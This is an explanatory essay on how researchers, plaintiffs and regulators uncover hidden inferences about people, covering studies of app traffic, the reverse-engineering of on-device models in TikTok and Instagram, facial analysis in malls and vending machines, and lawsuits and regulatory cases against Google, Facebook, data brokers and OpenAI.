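Traffic can also be evidence against a suspicion. In an interview for The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 9.15.18* (2018), the computer scientist Christo Wilson described a "persistent rumor" that smartphones spy on their owners. He had tested part of it with Pan, Ren and other colleagues. For *Panoptispy* (2018), they collected 17,260 Android apps and ran 9,100 of them on ten phones. They mostly chose apps that asked for access to the camera or microphone, or that contained code that could capture the screen.

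A program tapped and swiped at random in each app for up to 16 minutes while a proxy decrypted the traffic. The researchers then searched the data for the sequences of bytes that mark the start of image, audio and video files. (A JPEG image always begins with the bytes FF D8 FF.) To check the method, they wrote an app that uploaded known files, and recovered all except uncompressed audio.

The researchers found no app that uploaded recorded sound. They found 21 cases of apps sending images or video, and classed 12 of these as leaks because the upload was unexpected or lacked encryption. The delivery app GoPuff started recording its own screen as soon as the user opened it, and sent the video, which could include the user's postcode, to an analytics company called Appsee. Android required no permission for this. GoPuff removed Appsee's code after the researchers reported it. A conference app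 sent 45 screenshots to a testing service, including one that showed a message to another attendee. Several photo editors uploaded users' pictures to their own servers without clearly saying so.

If the 9,100 apps were a random sample and the test caught every upload of recorded sound, finding none would mean, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about one in 3,000 apps make such uploads under the test's conditions. The sample was not random, but the researchers favoured apps with access to the microphone, which made finding such an upload more likely. This estimate covers the share of apps, not of users, and a single very popular app could affect hundreds of millions of people.

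The test's conditions leave larger gaps. Pan and colleagues did not examine what apps do in the background or what iPhone apps do, and random tapping seldom gets past a login screen. The search also could not recognise speech in other forms. Two voice assistants, Hound and Robin, turned speech into text on the phone and uploaded only the text. The researchers inspected unusually large uploads by hand, but only those of at least 100 kilobytes. An hour of continuous speech at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, or about 50 kilobytes of text, which is below that threshold.

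The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary Android apps in 2018 were not routinely uploading recordings of speech while people used them. It is weak evidence about apps that transcribe speech and upload only the text, and weaker still about a phone that runs a model and uploads only the conclusion, which might be a few bytes.

### When ChatGPT switched models

The data a device receives can reveal more than the data it sends, which is what investigators usually examine. On 27 September 2025 a ChatGPT user reported on X that the service was passing some messages to a model the user had not chosen. The evidence was in the data sent with ChatGPT's answers, which include fields the page does not display. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), a fuller account published under a pseudonym the next day, examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT.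 In some of them, the field that names the responding model contained "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model that OpenAI had not documented. Other fields showed that an "autoswitcher" was enabled and had chosen the model.

These fields show that a switch took place, but not why. To find the reason, Lex compared messages that had triggered a switch with messages that had not. The request "Distil that last reply for me" went to the ordinary model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. (Nexus was the tester's name for the chatbot.) Lex concluded that the system reacted to any emotional or personal language, but the evidence does not support so broad a conclusion. The two messages came at different points in a conversation, differed in more than one way and were not part of a randomised test. An experiment that randomly assigned neutral or affectionate wording to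 many new conversations could have settled the question.

Lex called the system undisclosed, but OpenAI had announced part of it more than three weeks earlier. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, whichever model the user had selected. It gave the example of a conversation in which the system detected "signs of acute distress".

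Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced that OpenAI had started testing a system that might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said the system chose a model separately for each message, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. This description is broader than "acute distress", and the replacement could be a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5. The Decoder reported that users received no notice of a switch, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* added that they could not turn the feature off.

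The response data and Turley's statement together establish that OpenAI's system classified messages as sensitive or emotional and used the result to choose a model. OpenAI had described the plan in general terms but did not tell users when it affected them. Data on the user's side rarely points to a classification made on the operator's servers, and it did so here only because OpenAI chose to include the model's name in the response.

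The system could classify messages without inferring a trait of their author, as with OpenAI's rule against ads in sensitive conversations. OpenAI has since described analyses that come closer to a judgement about the person. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which the company could work out only by analysing messages for such signs. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs that a user might harm themselves or someone else. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT can draw on them in later conversations. Without this announcement, users who recorded their own traffic would have found evidence of the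 summaries only if OpenAI had included some trace of them in the response data.

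## What has been found inside apps and devices?

Outsiders can learn little about inference on a company's servers from recorded network traffic, but some inference now happens before any data leaves the device. Companies used to run image-analysis models in the cloud. Phones are now fast enough to run these models, which saves money, as the doctoral student Jack West explained in an article from the University of Wisconsin-Madison. When a model runs on a phone, anyone who controls the phone can examine the model.

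Suppose the imagined chatbot company built its pregnancy model into its phone app, so that the phone scored each message before sending it. An investigator could find the code that runs the model, read a label such as "pregnancy_prob" beside its output and see that the model runs whenever the user presses "send". They could then type test messages and watch the score change. Because they could read the estimate directly, they would not need a permutation test to show that the app estimates pregnancy.

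### How researchers read the models in Instagram and TikTok

West, Thiemt and colleagues (2024), in *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels*, examined the Android versions of Instagram and TikTok in this way. They faced three obstacles. Developers scramble the names in their code, so a function that analyses faces may have a meaningless name such as "Xb.z". Some of the code is in a form meant for the phone's processor, which is hard for people to read. And a typical app calls tens of thousands of functions a second, so a phone that recorded all of them would grind to a halt. The researchers worked around these obstacles in four steps:

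1. Modify the phone's operating system so that it logs function calls at a few central points, with the data that goes into each function and the result that comes out.
2. Use the app normally, then search the log for signs of machine learning. Even if an app's function names are scrambled, its results may include readable words or lists of numbers between 0 and 1, which look like probabilities.
3. Trace the path from the image to the result. The researchers converted the app's code back into a more readable form. Where the code decided its next step only while running, they followed it with Frida, a tool that intercepts function calls in a running app.
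4. Feed in images whose contents are known, and record the scores.

The researchers ran each model inside its app and collected the results rather than copying the model out, which would have raised legal and ethical problems.

In TikTok, the second step revealed messages that listed the number of faces in view, their positions, an age and a value named "boy prob". The function that produced these messages had no searchable name, so a search of function names alone would probably have missed it. The researchers guessed that "boy prob" was the probability that a face was male, and in their tests on labelled photographs the value did tend towards 1 for men and 0 for women.

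| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| When the model ran | Whenever the app's camera was on, even with no filter selected | When the user chose a photo for a Reel (a short video) or recorded one, before posting |
| What it produced | Number of faces, age, "boy prob" | Scores from 0 to 1 for 512 concepts |
| Where the results went | An encrypted file on the phone | The ten highest scores went on to further processing |
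| How the researchers tested it | They displayed photographs on a screen in front of the phone and analysed 44,903 results | They fed in 42,130 photographs and a set of computer-generated faces directly |

Most of Instagram's concepts describe what is in a picture, such as "spaghetti", "giraffe" and "eiffel tower". A few are closer to sensitive traits, including "child", "wheel chair", "crucifix" and "khimar", a head covering that some Muslim women wear. A high score for "crucifix" describes a photo, so concluding that the user is Christian would take a further step.

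To check whether the labels mean what they appear to mean, West and colleagues matched 87 of the concepts to categories in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. Instagram's scores were higher for pictures that contained the object than for those that did not.

The tests also revealed associations that nobody could have found by reading the labels. When the researchers fed in generated faces against a plain grey background, images of Asian women had the highest average score for "great wall of china". That score therefore carried some information about ethnicity. The researchers compared averages between groups, so the result does not show that the scores could reveal a particular person's ethnicity.

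TikTok's age estimates were poor for young people. For children aged two or under, the median estimate was 13, so an age check that used this model to block users under 13 would have let about half of them through. The gender scores were least certain for Black people. Some of the error may have come from the test setup, in which the phone filmed pictures on a screen. These errors do not weaken the finding that TikTok's app estimated the age of whoever was in front of the camera.

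### What the code left open

For TikTok, the study established three of the five claims set out at the start: the app collected images of faces, inferred age and gender from them, and stored the results, at least on the phone. For Instagram, it established collection and inference. The researchers did not find out what either company used the results for.

The scores may have innocent uses. TikTok's model runs alongside the code for face filters, which have to locate a face. TikTok's chief executive told the US Congress that the company tries to compare the age users give with the videos they post. An age estimate would help with that, though the study doesn't connect this model to those checks. Instagram might use its "nudity" score to catch prohibited pictures. The scores could also inform advertising, but an investigator would have to trace them further or find ads that changed with them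 to show that.

Following them further is difficult because both apps resist inspection. West and colleagues noticed that the apps seemed to run fewer functions when Frida was attached. A model that never runs in the laboratory may therefore still run on ordinary phones.

The opposite mistake is to assume that all the code in an app runs. TikTok's app contained code for detecting beauty and facial expressions, but the researchers never saw it run. Someone who had only read the code might have reported that TikTok rates its users' looks. Instagram's app had a database with columns for "smiling" and "aesthetic" scores. It added an entry for each new picture in the phone's gallery, but every score was zero. These features may have been abandoned or unfinished, or the companies may have switched them on only for some users.

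Whether the companies had told their users is also debatable. TikTok wrote in its privacy policy that it uses people's information to infer traits such as age and gender. Instagram's policy covered using data from its camera feature for analytics and personalised recommendations. But West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) checked the policies again for *Impressively Scary* and could not confidently match the wording to either model.

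In that follow-up study, researchers interviewed 21 adults to find out what users understood, then let them try both models on themselves and see the results in real time. Before the demonstration, ten did not expect an app to analyse a photo they had only opened. Participants objected that TikTok's model ran without notice whenever the camera was on, and one recalled using the phone in the shower. The timing of Instagram's model bothered them less, because they had to choose a picture first, but 19 described its hundreds of labels as random.

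Two weeks after the last interview, the researchers surveyed all the participants. Of the 17 who replied, eight said they had changed their behaviour, including four who had said in the interview that they would not. One had blocked TikTok from using the camera and microphone. These reports are weak evidence of how the public would react, since the sample was small, people described their own behaviour and there was no comparison group. The study is better evidence of how well the companies' policies inform users. Most participants had a university degree, and if they did not know what the apps were doing, the policies are unlikely to have informed many other people.

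### Devices exposed by accident

West and colleagues chose their targets. Two well-known Canadian cases began with a screen that displayed something the public was not supposed to see.

In July 2018 someone posted a photo on Reddit of a screen at Chinook Centre, a shopping mall in Calgary. The screen showed code that included the names "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". The mall's owner, Cadillac Fairview, was running face-analysis software in the digital directories of 12 malls, using cameras that were hard to notice behind the glass. After press reports, the privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia investigated and reported their findings in *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020).

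Cadillac Fairview told the commissioners that the software estimated shoppers' age and gender and kept nothing else. It commissioned a report from an engineering professor, who concluded that the stored estimates were anonymous. The professor had seen only parts of the code. The commissioners' technical analysts copied records from one of the directories and then obtained the full database from Mappedin, the company that supplied the software. They found that it processed each face as follows:

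1. It detected a face and held an image of it in memory for a few milliseconds.
2. It converted the image into a list of numbers that distinguishes that face from others.
3. It estimated the probability that the person belonged to each of eight age groups, and that the person was male or female. One record gave a 54 per cent probability for ages 38 to 43, 33 per cent for ages 48 to 53, and 90 per cent for male.
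4. It overwrote the image and sent the rest to Mappedin's servers, with the time and the location of the camera.

As the company had said, it did not keep the images, apart from some test recordings. But Mappedin's database contained 5,061,324 of the lists of numbers from the second step. Mappedin could not explain why it had stored them, because the programmer responsible had left. The number of people affected is unknown, because the software gave a new identifier to anyone who left the camera's view and came back, so the same person could be counted more than once.

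Cadillac Fairview told CTV News that the five million items "are not faces" but sequences of numbers that the software used to categorise shoppers anonymously. The commissioners regarded the sequences as sensitive biometric data, because each came from a particular person's face and could help distinguish that person from others. FaceNet, the software that produced them, was designed to recognise faces. The commissioners found no evidence that anyone had used the sequences to identify shoppers.

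The company's privacy policy also mentioned cameras that might help in "predicting demographic information", but the passage was in the middle of a 5,000-word document. Stickers on the doors of its Toronto mall said that the cameras were for safety and security, and referred shoppers to the policy. The commissioners concluded that shoppers had not given valid consent.

Mach (2026), in *BCCA*, reported that in August 2026 British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld a decision that shoppers could not bring a class action over the cameras. The lower court had admitted the commissioners' report as evidence, but not as proof that its contents were true. It found that the plaintiffs had failed to prove that the cameras recorded facial images or that the software created personal information about them. Better technical evidence alone would not have saved the case, because the lower court had also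 found that a class action was not the best way to resolve the claims, and the plaintiffs did not appeal that finding.

The second accident happened at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, where a snack vending machine malfunctioned in February 2024 and displayed an error message naming the program "Invenda.Vending.FacialRecognition.App.exe". Students complained to the province's privacy commissioner. Invenda, the manufacturer, replied in a letter that its software worked entirely inside the machine, did not store or transmit images, and could not recognise anyone.

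According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025), the snack machines analysed the face of anyone close enough and estimated the person's age and gender. When someone bought a snack, the machine uploaded those estimates to Invenda's cloud service with the time and the item purchased. The university said the software could produce an estimate for at most 80 per cent of sales.

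The commissioner found no evidence that the machines had kept any images, but still ruled against the university. A sample image in the technical documents was of photographic quality, and under Ontario law, holding a picture for even milliseconds counts as collecting personal information. The collection was a privacy breach because the university had no legal authority for it and had not told anyone about it. The university had not known that the machines analysed faces until one broke down.

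In the Waterloo case, the commissioner relied on manuals, contracts and letters that the university provided. In the mall case, the investigators copied the data themselves, and the data contradicted the company's assurance that it kept only anonymous estimates. The conclusion that Invenda's machines kept no images is therefore less well supported than the finding that Mappedin's database held five million facial representations.

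Both cases also show that a system's name is an unreliable guide to what it does. The name "FacialRecognition" suggested that the vending machine identified its customers, but according to the university, the program only received data from another company's audience-measurement software. Cadillac Fairview's name for its system, "Anonymous Video Analytics", suggested less than the system did. In the vending machine case, the university also misidentified the software supplier, so the first version of the Ontario report named the wrong company, and the commissioner had to issue a corrected version in August 2025.

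An error message can show that a program is installed, but investigators still have to establish what it does. Such errors also don't show how common the practice is, because people don't complain about machines that never malfunction.

### A police app in Xinjiang

Anyone can download Instagram and examine its code, but some of the most harmful systems run on devices that the people they affect never handle. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) analysed one such system, an app for police and other officials in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the government has subjected 13 million Turkic Muslims to heightened repression.

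The app connects officials to a central system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform combines data about residents and flags some as potential threats, and the authorities have detained some of those people and sent them to political education camps. Human Rights Watch reported on the platform in February 2018 without knowing specifically which kinds of people and behaviour it targeted. The organisation learned this by taking apart a copy of the app it had obtained early that year. The work took 14 months and involved the German security firm Cure53, according to Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group Details How China Uses a Mobile App to Spy*.

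Officials use an app like this to exchange information with the platform, so it has to contain the categories they work with. An investigator can read those categories even without access to the platform itself. They are strong evidence of what the authorities look for, but much weaker evidence of how the platform combines its data to decide whom to flag, because that decision does not have to happen on the officer's phone. An investigator also cannot tell from the code how many people the system flagged or how often it was wrong.

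### When the inference moves to a server

A company can stop outsiders from examining its model by keeping it on its own servers. If the chatbot company moved its pregnancy model there, as the designers of Priva-See did with their model, an investigator could take the whole app apart and find nothing about pregnancy. Inspecting apps is therefore of limited use for chatbots, whose largest models are generally too big to run on a phone.

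Companies can also protect a model that stays on the device. Google offers developers a tool that checks whether an Android phone has been modified, and researchers must modify a phone to do this kind of work. In the follow-up study, West and colleagues reported that both TikTok and Instagram used the tool, and that the researchers knew of no way around it. They could examine the two image models because the companies had not given them such protections. Other parts of the apps were protected, including functions that download more models, which was one reason the researchers could not trace what happened to the scores.

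Even when a server makes the inference, the device may hold clues. If the chatbot company's app included an unused screen headed "Offers for expecting parents", an investigator would have good reason to run the fake-account experiment, but the screen would not prove that the company had scored anyone. Likewise, the mall directory's records showed what it sent to Mappedin, but only Mappedin's database showed what Mappedin had kept.

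## What do access requests, lawsuits and regulators bring out?

The Canadian privacy commissioners found five million facial representations because they obtained Mappedin's database, which no shopper could have done. Outsiders have three legal routes to such records, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Route | Who can use it | How long it takes | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access request | Anyone whose data the organisation holds, in places with such a law | One month under the GDPR, or up to three for complex requests; years if the organisation refuses and the person sues | Whatever the person chooses to publish |
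| Discovery | The parties to a lawsuit | Often more than a year | Open hearings and unsealed court filings |
| Regulator's investigation | A public authority, sometimes after a complaint | Months to years | Usually the decision or settlement, seldom the files behind it |

A user of the imagined company's chatbot might obtain a record that reads "pregnant, 0.93" by filing an access request. Someone suing the company could also get the emails in which its managers decided to build the score. Some regulators could demand both without a lawsuit, and then order the company to delete the score and the model that produced it.

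### A postal service that guessed how people vote

In January 2019 the investigative website Addendum revealed that Austria's postal service was guessing its customers' politics. The company had compiled up to 2.2 million profiles of likely party allegiance and sold them to political parties for election campaigns, according to *Austria's Post Office under fire over data sharing* (2019).

Addendum told Austrians that the profiles existed, but not what their own profiles contained, so the campaign group epicenter.works published a form for requesting personal data. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reported that people downloaded it nearly 2,000 times within a week. The postal service's data sheet on a person had more than 40 entries besides name, address, age and gender, including a party preference.

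The postal service answered that this entry was only an estimated probability, generated in much the same way as an election poll. This was a weak defence because it confirmed that the service had inferred the preference. The service had also attached its estimate to a named person, whereas a pollster would report only that, for example, 40 per cent of women over 60 in a district support a party.

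Austria's data protection authority found that Österreichische Post lacked the explicit consent it needed from people. The authority banned the processing and ordered the company to erase the data, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finalises investigation into Österreichische Post AG* from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. In October 2019 the authority also fined the company 18 million euros. EDPB's *Administrative criminal proceedings of the Austrian data protection authority against Österreichische Post* (2019) attributes the fine partly to the political profiles and partly to the use of data on parcels and house moves for marketing.

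A court overturned the fine in November 2020, according to the company, which is quoted in Post & Parcel's *Austrian Data Protection Authority impose fine of EUR 9.5 million*. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Austrian Post* now lists the fine at 16 million euros, which suggests that a smaller one later replaced it. The 9.5 million euro fine was a separate penalty over access requests. According to DataGuidance's summary of the company's account, the company had accepted data protection inquiries by post, web form and customer service, and the authority ruled that it must accept them by email too.

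A reply to an access request can be strong evidence that a company stores a label about someone, and that it inferred the label if the person never supplied the information. Replies from many people can also show how the company arrived at its labels. If everyone of the same age on a street has the same party score, the company is probably scoring age groups and neighbourhoods. People can sometimes also find out who received the label. In 2023, in another case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can normally demand the names of the recipients of their data.

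A reply that contains no label is much weaker evidence. The company may never have inferred the trait, or may have discarded the result. It may also have left the label out, since it does the search itself. In the Echo study, Amazon's reply for the religion account listed no interests, which could have meant any of these things. People also have to know which company to ask. The Austrians knew because journalists had already found the profiles.

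### The right to an explanation

In the EU, people can sometimes demand an explanation of a decision as well as a copy of their data. In the leading case, C-203/22, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a phone contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator, an Austrian court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved".

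It remained unclear what that information had to contain. A court in Vienna referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union in February 2022, and the Court answered three years later in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). In the passage that datenschutz notizen quotes, the Court requires the company to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach a result such as a credit profile. The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must allow the person to challenge the decision.

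The company can meet this duty without handing over its algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The Court considered a complex formula alone to be an inadequate explanation. It suggested that a company might instead tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell a customer that they would have passed with the same income but a different postcode.

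Investigators try to make this comparison with fake accounts, but here the company makes it with its own model and a real person's data. An honest answer could settle whether a lender relies on postcode, which the earlier experiment needed four groups of accounts to test. The person still has to trust the answer, although investigators could check it by running that experiment.

Two limits reduce the ruling's value for detecting hidden inference. If a company argues that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, so the customer may never see all of it. The right to an explanation also applies only to automated decisions that have legal effects or affect a person as seriously. A refused contract can qualify, but an offer of a pram probably does not. A user of the imagined chatbot company could still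 request the pregnancy score as personal data, without being entitled to an explanation of how the company calculated it.

### Google's guess about private browsing

Plaintiffs in a lawsuit can demand internal emails and raw logs and question engineers under oath, so they don't have to rely on the company's summary of its own records. In *Brown v. Google*, the plaintiffs sued over data collection and found an inference they had not known about.

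The case concerned Incognito, the private mode of Google's Chrome browser, whose opening screen told users that they could "browse privately". Five users sued in June 2020, complaining that when someone in Incognito visited a website that used Google's advertising or analytics tools, the browser also sent Google a message. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Google's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023), the message contained the page's address, the user's internet address and details of the device. Anyone could have observed this by recording the browser's traffic, but the plaintiffs needed Google's logs to find out what it did with the data.

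Those logs contained fields that recorded whether a visit was probably private. One was called "maybe_chrome_incognito". The fields relied on something Chrome did to protect privacy:

1. In ordinary browsing, Chrome attaches a piece of data called the X-Client-Data header to its requests to Google.
2. In Incognito, Chrome leaves the header out, so that Google cannot use it to connect a person's private and ordinary browsing.
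3. A request from Chrome without the header is therefore likely to come from Incognito.
4. Google's software checked for the header and recorded the result in the log.

Swift (2022), in *Google battles sanctions in US hearing over 'Incognito' privacy evidence*, reported that the engineers said they wanted to know because Incognito traffic helped them estimate how much revenue Google would lose by blocking third-party cookies. These small files let an advertising company recognise a browser on many websites, and Google was considering whether to block them. The engineers testified that they had never aimed to identify individual users.

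Chris Liao, who managed a team in Google's advertising division, disagreed with the plaintiffs about how well the method worked, calling the missing header "not very reliable as an indicator". Under cross-examination, however, he accepted that the missing header and other markers could pick out everyone in Incognito, along with some unrelated cases. Both statements can be true. Suppose that 3 visits in 100 are private, and that the header is missing from those three and from one ordinary visit. Checking for the missing header would catch every private visit, but a quarter of the visits it marked would be ordinary. That may be too inaccurate for judging one person but good enough for estimating revenue. Liao's colleague Bert Leung had been less cautious in a 2020 email, where he put Incognito's share of Chrome users at 3.08 per cent and called the figure a "ground truth".

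The inferred fact was a browsing mode rather than a personal trait, though the choice of mode may still hint at something sensitive. The district court cited expert evidence that people use private browsing to look up health conditions, plan how to leave an abuser, or date people of the same sex without being outed. But the field marks all of these people the same way as someone buying a surprise present, so it does not distinguish between them. The public evidence does not show that Google used the field to infer any such trait.

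### How the fields came to light

*Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2024) gives the plaintiffs' account of the facts, which Google rejected even though it supported the settlement. In April 2021 the court ordered Google to produce all the data it held on the named plaintiffs so they could test its statements about storage. The court then appointed a special master, an outside expert who supervises a technical part of a case. After a year and 21 hearings and conferences, the plaintiffs had 76 gigabytes of data in 13,483 files.

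In May 2022 Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ruled that Google had violated three court orders by concealing three of the relevant fields and the logs that contained them. She barred Google from using certain arguments and witnesses at trial, and proposed telling the jury about the concealment. Google also had to pay more than $971,000 towards the plaintiffs' legal fees (The Washington Times, 2022). Its lawyers had argued that the company hid nothing and that documents often emerge late in large cases.

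At the hearing before that ruling, the judge asked whether other fields of this kind might exist. Google's lawyer Viola Trebicka replied that the company did not believe so, but conceded it was possible in theory. In March 2023 the judge found that Google had disclosed further logs too late, and that its violations were "far more extensive" than the court had known. The additional sanctions included a $79,000 payment, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The settlement lists four detection fields, one more than the first ruling covered.

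Discovery also produced evidence of what Google's staff thought, which experiments on the browser could not have revealed. One internal document called Incognito "effectively a lie", and another called it a "problem of professional ethics and basic honesty". Google's marketing chief wrote to its chief executive about the company's "really fuzzy, hedging language". The plaintiffs' lawyers chose these remarks from 5.8 million pages. The remarks show that people at Google, including senior staff, knew users might misunderstand the mode, but not that the company set out to deceive anyone.

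The evidence on how Google used the data is more contested. The plaintiffs' technical expert concluded that Google stored private and ordinary browsing in the same logs and used those logs to personalise ads. Google denied associating private browsing with users' profiles. In August 2023 the district court refused to decide the case without a trial, relying partly on the expert's evidence. It ruled only that the plaintiffs had enough evidence to continue, and a jury would have had to decide whether that evidence was true.

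### What the case cost, and how it ended

The parties settled the case in December 2023, weeks before trial. By then the plaintiffs had filed 34 motions to compel Google to produce evidence, and their lawyers had paid experts close to $5 million. They had also hired 11 people with engineering backgrounds just to read technical documents. Few people who suspect a hidden inference could find lawyers willing to commit that much money and work without knowing whether they will win.

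Much of what such a case uncovers stays secret for a long time, or permanently. Courts issue protective orders, which limit who may see the material a company hands over, and they can seal filings that quote it. When The Washington Times reported the $971,000 penalty in July 2022, the order describing Google's misconduct was still under seal, so the public could not yet read the full reasons for the penalty.

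Under the settlement, Google agreed to tell Incognito users that it collects their data, to delete the detection fields, and to delete billions of records or strip them of identifying details. It also agreed to keep blocking third-party cookies in Incognito by default for five years. *Google is quietly deleting billions of records from Chrome users* (Liedtke, 2024) reports that the records came from more than 136 million people in the United States and that Google claimed it had never used them. Deleting the data protects those people but also destroys evidence that could have been used to test Google's claim.

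The settlement did not pay damages to the users the plaintiffs represented, who could still sue individually. A group of 185 users asked to join the case to seek damages for everyone. In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit rejected their request on appeal as too late (*Brown v. Salcido*). The case had by then run for nearly six years without a final judgment. The same users had sued in a California court, which found that some of their claims had expired. People can't sue over a practice they don't know about, so a company that conceals one for long enough may escape some of the consequences.

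### When the company cannot find the data

Discovery also depends on the company knowing where its data is. In the lawsuit that followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users, a court ordered Facebook to hand over what it had collected about the plaintiffs. The Intercept (2022) reported that Facebook supplied mostly what any user could get from its "Download Your Information" tool and argued that everything else was outside the scope of the case. In 2020 the judge ruled that Facebook must also disclose data it had obtained from elsewhere or inferred.

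Two years later, the parties were still arguing about what that meant. In March 2022 the special master, Daniel Garrie, asked two senior engineers what personal data about 55 of Facebook's internal systems held. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, said that no single person could answer. He explained that the company produced few diagrams or documents describing its systems, and that the code often served as its own documentation. When Garrie asked how to find out which systems held data that a machine had inferred about users, Zarashaw said he didn't know.

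Facebook might have been able to find the answer. Zarashaw said that it would take a significant effort by a team, and Meta told The Intercept that it was no surprise that one engineer could not locate everything. Meta also had an interest in making the task seem difficult. But if the testimony is even roughly accurate, every method that relies on a company's own search is less reliable. People answering an access request honestly might omit an inferred label because they do not know it exists. Zarashaw acknowledged that finding the gaps in the download tool would take more work than building it had.

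Meta agreed in December 2022 to settle the case for $725 million. The settlement paid users but did not give them the list of inferences that the special master had been trying to obtain.

### Regulators' cases

A regulator can often demand records before anyone has filed a lawsuit. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can compel companies to produce documents and testimony during an investigation. Three of its cases involved companies that drew conclusions about people who did not know they were being analysed.

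From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its shops. The software compared customers with a database of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct, and alerted staff to matches. In a December 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and discouraged employees from mentioning it. It also alleged that staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

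The FTC's most telling evidence came from the system's own alerts. In less than a week, the system reported one person's presence more than 900 times, in over 130 shops across the United States. Nobody could have made all those visits, so most of the alerts must have been wrong. Neither a customer in a single shop nor an investigator with a few volunteers could have discovered this, because the error is obvious only when someone compares alerts from many shops.

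Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and had to delete the images and any models built from them. It disputed the allegations, saying that the system was a pilot in a limited number of shops and that it had stopped using the system before the FTC's investigation began. Reuters had already revealed the programme in July 2020, using internal documents and its journalists' visits to shops.

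In December 2024 the FTC brought cases against two companies that traded phone location data. It alleged that one of them, Gravy Analytics, drew virtual boundaries around places and events, then sold lists of people whose phones had been inside them. The lists covered events related to medical conditions and places of worship. The company also allegedly sold characteristics it had derived from location, such as political activity and religious views.

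Mobilewalla's data came largely from the automated auctions that decide which ad appears in an app. Companies that take part in an auction receive information about the phone, often including its location. According to the FTC, Mobilewalla kept this information even when it did not win the auction. Between January 2018 and June 2020 it collected more than 500 million advertising identifiers paired with precise locations. It grouped people into categories for advertisers, including pregnant women, whom it identified by their visits to pregnancy centres, and Hispanic churchgoers. It also published an analysis of the race of people who attended the George Floyd protests in four cities in 2020.

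These two cases needed no experiment to show that an inference had been made, because a company that sells a list of pregnant women has already inferred who is pregnant and stored the result. The inference may often be wrong, since a phone in a pregnancy centre might belong to a receptionist or a courier, but the FTC's case did not depend on its accuracy. The people on the lists could hardly have found out for themselves, because most had probably never heard of either company and would not have known where to send an access request.

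Both companies agreed to restrictions on their use of sensitive location data, and the FTC finalized those restrictions in January 2025. As in the Rite Aid case, no court tested the allegations because the companies settled. The FTC publishes its complaints but rarely the documents behind them, so other investigators cannot check how typical the quoted examples are.

### Lawsuits over AI systems

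The largest known disclosure of chatbot records came from a copyright lawsuit. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles. To see how often ChatGPT reproduced the articles, they asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI proposed a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI later offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but the publishers objected. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing details that identified users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

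The order is a useful precedent because the court accepted a random sample as a compromise between no access and total access. Rare events can also be found in a sample of this size, since something that happens in one conversation in a million would appear about 20 times on average. If the publishers found no examples of a pattern, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it occurs in fewer than about one in 6.7 million conversations, assuming the conversations were independent.

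Detecting hidden inference would require a different sample, however. The publishers are entitled to the text of conversations, which may not include any scores or memory records that OpenAI keeps about the user. Removing identifying details protects users but makes it harder to tell whether ChatGPT treats older and younger people differently. A better sample would consist of accounts, with their internal fields attached, instead of separate conversations. The plaintiffs would also have to make sure that the company had listed all of those fields, as *Brown v. Google* shows. Under a protective order, the public would see only what was disclosed in open court.

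Two lawsuits over hiring software deal more directly with sensitive traits. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that a program made the decision, but not that it had inferred his age, race or health.

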